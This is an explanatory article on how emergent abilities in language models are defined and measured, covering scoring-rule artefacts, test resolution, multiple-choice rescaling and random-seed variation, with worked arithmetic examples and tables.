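# Measuring emergent abilities in language models and separating the effects of dialogue from those of scale

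## What an emergent ability is and what else can look like one

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. It can write an essay, translate a letter or add two numbers by repeatedly picking a likely piece and adding it to the text. An emergent ability is one that small language models lack and large ones have. The phrase came into wide use in 2022, after researchers, mainly at Google, collected dozens of tasks on which models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, policymakers paid attention because a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, is harder to handle if it appears without warning.

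Deciding whether an ability is emergent requires measurement, which can easily go wrong. A researcher tests models that differ in size, and usually in many other ways, using one wording of the questions and one scoring rule, then infers a cause from the resulting curve. If the task takes place in a conversation, part of the model's success may be due to the person typing.

### The vocabulary of scale and prompting

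A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside it that training adjusts. They start out random, and training changes them a little at a time so that the model predicts its training text better. Developers count them in millions (M) or billions (B). GPT-3 175B, for example, is the version of OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters.

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or groups of digits. In *Close enough?*, a study of multiplication errors, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) point out that Meta's Llama 3 has a single token for any whole number of up to three digits, while Alibaba's Qwen models process numbers one digit at a time. The same arithmetic problem can therefore be a different task for two models.

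"Scale" can mean parameters, training data or training computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A common rule of thumb estimates computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, so the 13B version took about 6 × 13×10⁹ × 300×10⁹ ≈ 2.3×10²² operations. In a family like this, where the amount of data is fixed, parameters and computation rise together, so results from that family alone can't separate their effects.

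Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model does nothing except predict the next token of ordinary text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does so:

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the test text and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower loss is better, and a model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39. Loss falls smoothly as scale grows, so a sudden jump in ability looks odd. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) describes this fall as a power law, with loss proportional to training computation raised to a small negative power, between −0.07 and −0.35 depending on the kind of task. At −0.07, each doubling of computation reduces loss by about 5%.

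Post-training is whatever training follows pretraining, such as instruction tuning (more training on tasks phrased as instructions) or reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.

A model's context is all the text available to it when it answers, including earlier turns of a conversation. In-context learning means doing a task from examples or instructions in the context, with no change to the weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested in-context learning in three settings in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one solved example, and a few-shot prompt includes as many examples as fit, typically 10 to 100. They left open whether the model learns the task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

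Chain-of-thought prompting is few-shot prompting in which the solved examples include the working, which leads the model to write out its own. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) includes a problem about cutting a four-foot wire into six-inch pieces. Google's PaLM 540B converted four feet to 48 inches, divided by six and got eight pieces, while the smaller PaLM 62B multiplied four by six.

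### The 2022 definition and its two tests

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent when smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. That definition alone is too broad. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin object that every skill a child acquires, including language, is absent at first and present later. In practice, Wei and colleagues also require that performance stay near the level of random guessing until scale reaches some threshold and then climb well above it, and that extrapolation from the smaller models fail to predict the climb.

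The accuracy expected from random guessing depends on the question format. It is 25% for multiple-choice questions with four options, and practically zero for arithmetic problems where the model must write the answer itself, because hundreds of answers are possible.

Arithmetic is their best-known example. On a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then began to improve at about 2×10²² operations, with 13B parameters. LaMDA, a Google model built for dialogue, began to improve at about 10²³ operations, with 68B parameters.

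A model that has begun to succeed at a task may still be far from mastering it. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) gives scores on three-digit addition of 1% for a model with 6B parameters, 8% for 13B and 80% for 175B. On two-digit multiplication, even GPT-3 175B scored only 29.2% in tests by Brown and colleagues.

Those three addition scores also show that the result of the extrapolation test depends on the choice of curve. If accuracy is plotted against the logarithm of the parameter count, a straight line through the two smaller models' scores predicts about 32% at 175B. The model scored 80%, so the ability counts as emergent by this test. An S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points predicts 99%, which is too high. Two rounded scores can't settle the shape of a curve, so a claim that extrapolation fails means little unless it specifies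 the curve, preferably one chosen before seeing the large model's score.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin raise a related objection. They argue that no result could refute the hypothesis that bigger models will gain some unforeseeable ability at some unforeseeable size, because it rules nothing out. They seem right about the general hypothesis, but a claim about one task, one family of models and one forecasting curve can be refuted, and claims like that are the ones worth testing.

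People have also made the opposite mistake of assuming that a flat curve will stay flat. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at 175B parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design was the cause and suggested training a model with a different one. According to Wei and colleagues, PaLM later scored above chance without that redesign, at 540B parameters and 2.5×10²⁴ training operations.

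### The same tasks on current small models

The arithmetic thresholds are now out of date. Wei and colleagues expected this. They wrote that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and they already knew of 14 tasks on which PaLM 62B scored above chance while GPT-3 175B and LaMDA 137B did not, despite having more parameters and using more training computation.

Models well below 13B parameters can now do three-digit addition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies from 98.5% to 100% on simple addition and subtraction for models of 7B to 9B with no post-training. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports about 99% accuracy for Llama 3 8B on three-digit additions with sums from 200 to 999. Addition now takes fewer parameters, but this comparison shows no fall in the computation needed. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb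 comes to some 7×10²³ operations, thirty times the figure for GPT-3 13B.

Multiplication without written working is still hard for small models. Bolton and colleagues asked five of them to complete bare products in at most ten tokens. Qwen3.5-2B got 66.6% right on products of up to two by two digits. Most of those problems were two-by-two, and the model must have solved about 63% of these even if it solved every easier one. That is more than double GPT-3's earlier score, with roughly a ninetieth of the parameters. Google's Gemma-4-E2B got 40%. Larger models did not always score higher. Over the whole set, which includes products of up to three by four digits, Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 60.8%, Qwen3.5-2B 56.4% and Llama-3.2-3B 25.0%.

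A model trained specifically for the task can be much smaller still. Lumbantobing and Situngkir (2026), in *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models*, trained a model of 86M parameters from scratch on 90,000 worked solutions, under 5% of the possible problems, and it solved over 80% of unseen problems with numbers of up to three digits. The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents for the smallest transformer (the type of network behind nearly all language models) that adds ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One agent produced a network with 6,080 parameters, and the other produced one with 1,644. Networks like these do nothing else. In 2020, a model needed billions of parameters to learn addition as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, but addition itself doesn't require that many.

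For recent commercial models, the difficulty has moved to longer numbers. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tests them on sums of up to 100 digits, and most already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

The threshold for an emergent ability depends on the model family, its training and the test. It also depends on whether scale is measured in training computation or parameters. DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla were trained with about the same computation, 5×10²³ operations, and both did far better than chance on a broad exam of general knowledge, but Gopher has 280B parameters and Chinchilla has 70B.

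### A definition that looks inside the model

For Krakauer and colleagues, none of these scores is enough to establish emergence. In physics and biology, they argue, the word marks a simpler description that does the work of a complicated one. Fluid dynamics predicts how water flows from a few bulk quantities, without the position and momentum of each molecule. They would keep "emergent" for a language model that performs a task and has also formed a new, compact internal representation that accounts for the performance, so that someone who knows it can ignore the individual weights. They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

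- a new internal organisation appears as the number of components grows;
- the system changes rapidly, as matter does at a phase transition, into an organisation that needs a new description;
- the system exploits compressed representations of its data;
- it finds new basic elements in which to encode regularities;
- what it gains on one task serves it on others.

By this standard, an abrupt rise in a score is weak evidence of emergence. They observe that a program that runs only once its last piece is in place also improves abruptly, and that this does not make the improvement emergent. They are more cautious about claiming emergence in language models than in water because training adjusts every component of a model to fit human text, so a clever behaviour may have come from the data.

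Wei and colleagues can identify an emergent ability from scores alone, provided the models tested cover enough sizes. Krakauer and colleagues need evidence of what happens inside a model, but they don't need a range of sizes. One of their candidates, for reasons unrelated to scale, is OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello that turned out to contain a representation of the board. They still stop short of calling this emergence, because a later study described the model's internals as a big bag of heuristics and the evidence that the board representation drives the predictions is weak.

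Some of the internal evidence exists for arithmetic too. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who found that language models represent numbers along a helix and that the helix plays a causal part in how they add. That looks like a new basic element of the kind on the list, although it leaves open whether smaller models lack it. Lumbantobing and Situngkir blocked their model's access to a step of its own working that the next step depended on, and compared the damage with that from blocking an irrelevant step. Blocking the relevant step did more harm, even before accuracy began its steep climb from under 10% to about 60%. At that stage the model followed the right procedure but got the small sums inside it wrong, so a good part of the mechanism was already in place while the score was still low.

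Someone who has only test scores can apply the 2022 definition but not the other. Below, "emergent" has the 2022 meaning unless otherwise stated.

### Techniques that help only above some size

Wei and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model is large enough. The threshold varies widely. Training a model to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" helped with eight-digit addition in models of 40M parameters or more. In one early study, instruction tuning hurt models of 8B parameters or fewer and helped at around 100B, though another team soon got it to work in an 11B model of a different design. Chain-of-thought prompting overtook plain prompting at about 10²³ operations.

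*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports LaMDA scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, that show the crossing.

| LaMDA parameters | Plain few-shot prompt (% correct) | Chain-of-thought prompt (% correct) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420M | 2.6 | 0.4 | −2.2 |
| 2B | 3.6 | 1.9 | −1.7 |
| 8B | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 68B | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
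| 137B | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |

Statisticians call this pattern an interaction because the effect of one factor, here the prompt, depends on the level of another, here the scale. Its size is a difference between differences, which from 8B to 137B is (14.3 − 6.5) − (1.6 − 3.2) = 9.4 percentage points. Averaging over the five sizes would hide it, because the mean benefit of chain of thought is about one point, which describes none of the five models. Because the benefit changes sign, no rescaling of accuracy that keeps the scores in the same order can remove the interaction. Such a rescaling could remove it if chain of thought helped every model but helped some more than others.

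The evidence is stronger at 137B than at 8B. At 137B, reordering the examples in the prompt changed either score by about 0.4 points, far less than the gap between the two scores. At 8B, the loss of 1.6 points is about twenty problems out of 1,319. Small models also often failed to produce a final answer that the scoring could detect, so part of the loss may come from unfinished answers rather than poor reasoning.

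The model size at which chain of thought starts to help also varies. On MAWPS, an easier set of word problems, it already raised PaLM's score at 8B parameters, from 26.2% to 30.5%. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, it still lowered LaMDA's score at 137B, from 25.5% to 20.6%.

GPT-3 175B solved 15.6% of GSM8K with a plain prompt and 46.9% with chain of thought, but neither figure measures the model's ability independently of the prompt. Colin Raffel, a co-author of the 2022 paper, acknowledged in *What Would the Chatbot Say?* (Communications of the ACM) that researchers can't yet separate what a model can do from how well it understands the prompt.

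"Interaction" also has an everyday meaning in this field, where "human–AI interaction" is a conversation with a model. The two meanings are easy to confuse in statistical studies of conversations. Suppose that working over several turns, instead of from one prompt, raised a small model's score and a large model's score by 5 points each. Dialogue would have an effect, but there would be no statistical interaction between dialogue and scale. If the large model gained 20 points instead, the interaction would be 15 points. Below, "dialogue" and "conversation" mean the exchange of turns, and "interaction" means only the dependence between factors.

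### Rival explanations

When a large model succeeds where a small one failed, its size is one candidate explanation, and it has at least six rivals.

- Scoring: a rule that gives credit only for a wholly correct answer can make steady improvement look like a jump, a possibility that Wei and colleagues raised themselves and that later critics built into a full dispute over metrics.
- Chance in training: the same recipe, run again with a different random seed, might have produced a model without the ability.
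- Training data: the larger model may have trained on more text that resembles the test, or on the test itself.
- Prompt: the wording, the length or the choice of examples may suit one model and confuse another.
- Dialogue: spreading a task over several turns can change the score even when the turns add no information about the task.
- User: the person in the conversation may supply the missing step, with a hint, a correction or a decision about which answer to keep.

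## Choosing a score that does not create or hide a jump

The scoring rule is the easiest of these rival explanations to check, because a researcher who has kept the models' answers can score them again under a different rule without rerunning the models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did this in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) with some of the best-known emergent abilities, and the jumps disappeared. They attributed the jumps to the metric, the rule that turns a model's output into a number.

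### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Their argument begins with the smooth fall of loss. Suppose that, within one family of models, the loss on each token of the right answer is a power of the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^a, where a is negative

The constant c is the size at which the loss would be 1. By the definition of loss, the probability given to the right token is then

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^a)

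and it climbs smoothly towards 1. Now let the answer be L tokens long, and give credit only if all L are right. If the chance of getting one token right does not depend on the others, then

exact match(N) ≈ p^L = exp(−L(N/c)^a)

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use a less strict rule, token edit distance, which counts the tokens one must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. For an answer of the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, or L(1 − p). With five tokens, the same models' results look very different under the two rules.

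| Chance that a token is right (p) | Exact match (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes one wrong token, as does raising it from 0.7 to 0.9, but the first increase adds 14 points of exact match and the second adds 42.

On a logarithmic axis for N, longer answers shift the exact-match curve towards larger models by a factor of L^(1/|a|) without making it steeper, because the formula has the same shape for every L. If a were −0.5, a five-token answer would need 25 times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same score. Over a fixed range of sizes, a researcher may therefore see only the top of the curve for short answers, but the flat stretch and the climb for long ones. Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy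 and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same kind of factor for answers with several fields that must all be right. On a panel of weak to mid-range current models, they found that exact match stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly. One system's success is weak evidence about scale, but the pattern is evidently not limited to the models of 2020.

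The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge. In a sum, a missed carry can make several digits wrong. If 90% of the tokens in a set of five-token answers are right, exact match could be as low as 50%, if each wrong answer has only one wrong token, or as high as 90%, if every token in each wrong answer is wrong. Assuming independence gives 59%. The formula also assumes that the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Many tests instead use the most probable token each time, so a right token with a probability of 0.6 is always chosen when the text before it is the same.

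### A check on GPT-3's addition scores

The GPT-3 scores on three-digit addition given earlier were 1% at 6B parameters, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. If the derivation holds, the negative logarithm of exact match should follow a power law in N. A power law fitted to the two smaller models has an exponent of −0.78 and predicts 72% at 175B, which is closer to the actual 80% than the straight line (32%) or the logistic curve (99%). The agreement is encouraging but loose, since rounding in the 1% score alone could move the forecast from 63% to 81%.

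An exponent of −0.78 is steep, though. For exact match to rise from 8% to 80%, the loss on the answer tokens has to fall about elevenfold between 13B and 175B. Loss on ordinary text, with an exponent of −0.07, falls by about a sixth over the same range. The scoring rule explains why an elevenfold fall in loss looks like a jump, but not why the loss on sums fell so much faster than the loss on text, which may be the more interesting question.

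### The tests on GPT-3, BIG-bench and vision models

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested four GPT-3 models, with 350M to 175B parameters, on multiplying two two-digit numbers and adding two four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact match stayed low and then jumped as model size increased. Edit distance for the same answers improved smoothly. Longer answers reduced exact match roughly geometrically and raised edit distance roughly in proportion to their length, as the formulas predict. But four models give only limited evidence of smoothness, especially since the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest.

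"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks from which many claims of emergence come. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed any sign of emergent abilities. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases appeared under either exact match or multiple-choice grade, which is 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. That share should be compared with how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most emergent abilities will appear under them whatever the cause.

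A better test keeps the task and the model family fixed and changes only the score. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports such a test for LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Tasks that jumped under multiple-choice grade no longer did so under the Brier score, a continuous measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the truth. The paper also includes a warning that a few jumps could appear by chance because there are so many combinations to search. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give some 88,000 combinations (the paper's own figure, about a million, is too high).

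"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" shows with vision models that a strict metric is enough to produce a jump where nobody had reported one. When small networks were trained to compress and rebuild photographs, their error fell smoothly as network size increased, but the number of images with an error below a cutoff rose sharply at a certain size. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly on single characters and abruptly when the score required several in a row to be right. These experiments can't show that any particular jump in a language model arose this way, and the paper says that genuine emergent abilities may exist.

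### What partial credit measures

In the Stanford HAI news article *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer calls the strict metrics "very harsh judges". Under exact match, a sum with one wrong digit scores the same as an answer that is off by a billion.

Lenient metrics have faults too. If the correct sum is 9724, the answers 2724 and 9723 both have an edit distance of one digit, although the first is off by 7,000 and the second by 1. Partial credit can also reward a shortcut. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 47 × 68 ends in 6 because 7 × 8 is 56. A model that had learned only this about multiplication would still improve on edit distance. Measuring accuracy separately for each digit would reveal the shortcut, since accuracy would be nearly perfect on the last digit and close to chance on the middle ones.

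Measuring edit distance in digits rather than tokens avoids a further problem when the models come from different families. A four-digit answer takes at least two tokens in Llama 3 and four in Qwen, so one wrong digit could make half of the answer's tokens wrong in Llama 3 and a quarter in Qwen.

Wei and colleagues had already looked for improvement in models whose scores stayed flat. On six BIG-bench tasks, LaMDA models with up to 27B parameters scored close to random, but their loss fell as they grew. Wei and colleagues still called the tasks emergent, because the loss did not indicate when the ordinary score would start to rise. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) similarly object that a smooth metric does not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about. This objection has less force where a formula such as p^L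 converts one score into the other, but no such formula is known for most tasks.

### Test-set resolution and PassUntil

Some curves are flat because the test has too few questions. A model that gets each digit of a five-digit answer right a quarter of the time has a true exact match of about 0.1%. On 100 questions, it will score zero with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. With 95% confidence, a zero on 100 questions rules out only true accuracies above about 3%. A researcher needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at 0.1%. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even under exact match.

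Generating more sums is easy, but good programming problems are harder to find. Hu and colleagues instead reuse each question. Their method, PassUntil, samples an answer at random from the model's probabilities, checks it, and repeats until r answers have passed. If this takes K attempts, the estimated chance of success is r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and stop at a cap such as 100,000 attempts. With r = 2, a model that passes for the second time on attempt 4,000 has an estimated chance of 2/4,000, or 0.05%.

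With r this small, the estimate is too high on average. If the true chance of success is 0.1% and r is 1, the average of 1/K over many repetitions is about 0.7%, because a lucky early pass produces a very large value. For r of 2 or more, using (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead removes the bias. PassUntil also needs a task on which guessing almost never succeeds, which excludes multiple choice. It measures success under random sampling, which may differ from how often the model's most probable answer is right.

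Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03B to 2.4B parameters and used those up to 1.5B to forecast the performance of the largest. Their curve has the same form as the one derived above, and it becomes a straight line if one plots log(−log(success)) against log N. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the forecast for one series was 5.987% and the result was 5.990%. The other three forecasts were less accurate, missing by 1.7%, 2.9% and, on a task of guessing films from emoji, 19% of the true value. The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way, from 1.5B to 2.4B parameters.

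A forecast can be wrong even when the curve is smooth. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which the model must pick up an unnatural pattern from examples. On five, success grew faster than the straight line predicts, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low. On the other three, the smallest models never passed within 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 questions.

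Answers that need several steps do not easily explain this acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if each step improves along its own power law, overall success falls behind the straight line, because the hardest step eventually limits improvement. They suggest that a large model may contain several mechanisms for the same task and that a better one takes over as the model grows, but they tested this only by fitting a curve. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". These five tasks give reason to doubt this, even with a very sensitive test.

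### Multiple choice and the wrong options

The formula p^L does not explain jumps in multiple choice, where the model need not produce a long string. The 2023 paper attributed those jumps to the step in the scoring rule. The probability of the right option may rise gradually, but the model gets no credit until that probability exceeds those of the other options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) later traced the calculation of the score stage by stage in five model families and twelve benchmarks.

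1. The model gives the right option a probability out of everything it could write next.
2. The scorer discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The option with the largest share becomes the model's answer, which scores 1 or 0.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the first-stage probability rose reliably with training computation. For about 90% of the questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computation. After rescaling, only 40% of the questions had a correlation that high, and converting the scores to accuracy weakened the relation further.

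Rescaling causes the problem because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right one of four options has a share of 0.4, the model answers correctly when the others have 0.2 each and incorrectly when one of them has the remaining 0.6. A model can even give the right option more probability and do worse. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong ones 0.01, with the rest going to other text. It answers correctly. A larger model, which has learned what an answer should look like, gives the right option 0.20, a plausible wrong one 0.30 and the other two 0.05 each. It answers incorrectly, although the right option's probability is ten times higher. A smooth rise in that probability may therefore reflect a better grasp of the format, and it can hide the point at which a model starts to distinguish right answers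 from wrong ones.

The Brier score has a similar weakness. It sums the squared differences between the probability given to each option and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the rest), so lower is better. A model that gives four options equal probability scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75. A model that puts 0.7 on an option picked at random and 0.1 on each of the others averages 1.02. If the second model starts to spread its probability evenly, its Brier score improves from 1.02 to 0.75 while its accuracy stays at 25%. The smooth Brier curves for LaMDA may therefore not reflect progress on the tasks at all.

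*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that on two broad exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, the Brier score fell early in training but was no better than chance until pretraining loss reached a certain level. Accuracy, the probability of the right option and the Brier score improved together only after that. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024), MMLU performance stayed flat and then rose sharply even under a Brier-type score that skips the rescaling. The same change of score removed the sharp rise on arithmetic and on questions in Persian, so its effect depends on the task.

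Comparing the right options with the wrong ones gives more direct evidence. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) does this with perplexity, the exponential of loss, on six BIG-bench tasks known for sudden improvement. Accuracy rose steeply once a model's perplexity on ordinary text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. In the models with 30B and 175B parameters, the gap in perplexity between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point, so their preference for the right option changed along with accuracy.

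### Other ways to hide or keep a jump

Averaging over easy and hard questions can itself create a flat stretch in the score. Suppose that as models grow, accuracy on the easy half of a test goes 50, 40, 60, 90%, while accuracy on the hard half goes 10, 20, 30, 60%. The average is 30, 30, 45, 75%. It stays the same between the first two models because accuracy falls on the easy half by as much as it rises on the hard half, where it doubles. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes this kind of cancellation as an illusion of stagnation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026) recommends separating the questions by difficulty before claiming emergence.

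For written answers, the loss on the worst token is a closer continuous counterpart to exact match than edit distance is, because one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) uses this score. If a model gives the five correct tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.50, 0.99 and 0.99, the average loss is 0.15 and the worst is 0.69. Small transformers trained on addition from different seeds still fell into a successful and an unsuccessful cluster under this score, so a strict scoring rule can't explain the split.

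Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since sharp changes also occur in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and inside models. Some of that evidence comes from following a single model through its training, so it better supports the claim that models learn suddenly than the claim that abilities depend on model size.

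### Putting a number on the jump

BIG-bench has two formulas for the shape of a scaling curve. Both start with the improvement I, the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Let d be the change in score from one model to the next larger one. Then

breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

A single large step hardly affects the median but raises the mean a lot, so a curve with a sudden jump has high breakthroughness and low linearity. The 2023 paper's emergence score is the same as breakthroughness.

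If four models have accuracies of 5, 10, 20 and 90%, the steps between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the squares of those steps are 25, 100 and 4,900. The median square is 100, whose root is 10, so the emergence score is the total rise of 85 points divided by 10, or 8.5. The mean square is 1,675, whose root is about 41, so linearity is 85/41, or about 2.1. If accuracy had risen from 5% to 90% in three equal steps, both would be 3. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo plot the emergence scores of BIG-bench tasks on an axis that runs to 600, so 8.5 looks small by comparison.

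The emergence score can easily reach the hundreds when accuracy is nearly flat across the smaller models. If the four accuracies were 5.0, 5.1, 5.0 and 90%, the score would be 850. If a short test had made the first three identical, the formula would divide by zero. Low resolution can therefore greatly inflate the score. The formulas also use model sizes only to put the models in order, so a researcher who skips the sizes between 13B and 175B gets a larger step, and the formulas don't correct for the gap. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo treat a high score only as a hint of emergence. It is useful for finding curves worth plotting in a large benchmark.

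### Which scores to report together

Since each score fails in its own way, the safest report gives several scores for the same outputs.

1. Before testing, choose the score that matters for the use in question and work out what guessing would earn. Keep every answer and every option's probability.
2. For written answers, report exact match, accuracy digit by digit (or step by step) and the loss on the worst token. Multiply the digit accuracies together and compare the product with exact match.
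3. For multiple choice, report accuracy, the total probability on the listed options and the right option's share of that total. If the Brier score appears, print its chance value beside it.
4. Give the number of questions. Where a score is zero, add questions or use PassUntil until the result can separate "rare" from "absent".
5. Divide the questions by a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the models' results, such as the number of carries in a sum.

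| Pattern across model sizes | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| Exact match jumps; digit accuracies rise steadily and their product matches it | The jump comes from requiring every digit to be right |
| Exact match jumps; digit accuracies rise steadily but their product is far from it | Errors bunch together, so p^L is the wrong conversion |
| Digit accuracies rise; exact match stays at zero after thousands of attempts | Part of the answer is improving, perhaps through a shortcut |
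| Total probability on the options rises; the right option's share does not | The models are learning the answer format |
| Brier score improves but stays at or above its chance value | The models are less overconfident and may know nothing new |
| The whole test jumps; each difficulty group changes steadily | The jump comes from the mix of questions |
| Strict and graded scores turn upwards at the same size | Scoring is an unlikely cause, and the other rivals remain |

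GPT-3's exact-match scores on addition were 1% with 6B parameters, 8% with 13B and 80% with 175B. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, these scores would require digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. Digit accuracy would then rise by 64 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between 6B and 13B, and by 44 points between 13B and 175B, so it would not accelerate. If measured digit accuracies were close to those figures, the jump could be attributed to scoring. If the 13B model instead got 70% of its digits right, independence would predict an exact match of 34%, and the researcher would have to find out why it scored only 8%.

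## Repeating training runs and comparing many models

The GPT-3 scores on three-digit addition (1%, 8% and 80%) come from one trained model at each size. Changing the metric can't show what a second 13B model would have scored if OpenAI had trained it on the same text with the same recipe but a different seed. The seed fixes the random starting weights and usually also the order of the training text. It hardly affects the results of many tests, but for some abilities it determines whether the model learns the task at all. In those cases, a curve drawn through one model per size mixes the effect of size with that of the seed.

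### How luck can look like a threshold

Suppose that every training run either succeeds and scores 90% or fails and scores 5%, and that size changes only the chance of success.

| Model size (smallest = 1) | Chance of success | Mean score over many runs | Most common score | One possible set of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 13.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 30.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 47.5% | 5% or 90%, equally often | 5% |
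| 4 | 0.7 | 64.5% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 81.5% | 90% | 90% |

The mean score rises by 17 points at every step, so no size in the table is special. A researcher who trains one model per size will still see a single clean jump about 57% of the time. The jump comes just before size 3 in 20% of cases, just after it in another 20%, and at one end of the range or the other in 17%. In a further 41% of cases, the score falls at least once as the models grow, and the researcher may conclude that scale harms the ability.

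Averaging a few runs is of limited help. Three runs at size 3 can average 5%, 33%, 62% or 90%, but no individual model scores 33% or 62%. With so few runs, it is better to plot each one as a separate point.

### Hundreds of small transformers

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, revised in February 2026, Zhao and colleagues looked for this pattern on two tasks, using transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. In the first task, the model received two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and had to count from one to the other. In the second, it had to add long numbers, writing the answer backwards and using markers that showed which digits belong together. The models trained on problems of length up to 30 for counting and 35 for addition. The tests used lengths of 60 and 40, so the models had to apply the procedure to longer problems than they had seen in training.

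The researchers trained 250 models per size on counting and 200 per size on addition. They varied depth (the number of layers) separately from width, measured in attention heads per layer. An attention head selects which earlier tokens the network draws information from. Each addition run took up to six hours on one graphics processor, so training all 200 models of one size could take up to 1,200 processor hours.

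At many sizes, the addition models fell into two groups, one that could handle 40-digit sums and one that mostly couldn't. These groups also remained distinct when measured by the loss on the worst token. As the models grew, the most common accuracy jumped from low to high, while the mean rose more smoothly. Zhao and colleagues counted runs with an accuracy above 20% as successes. The share of successful runs and their average accuracy also rose more smoothly, except for an abrupt change between two layers and three.

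Zhao and colleagues also drew scaling curves in the usual way, by following one seed number across sizes. Of the 250 seeds, seed 93 gave the sharpest jump on counting and seed 205 the straightest line. These extremes were chosen after the fact, so they show that both kinds of curve can occur but not how often. One seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different shapes, so using the same seed at every size does not make the comparison fairer.

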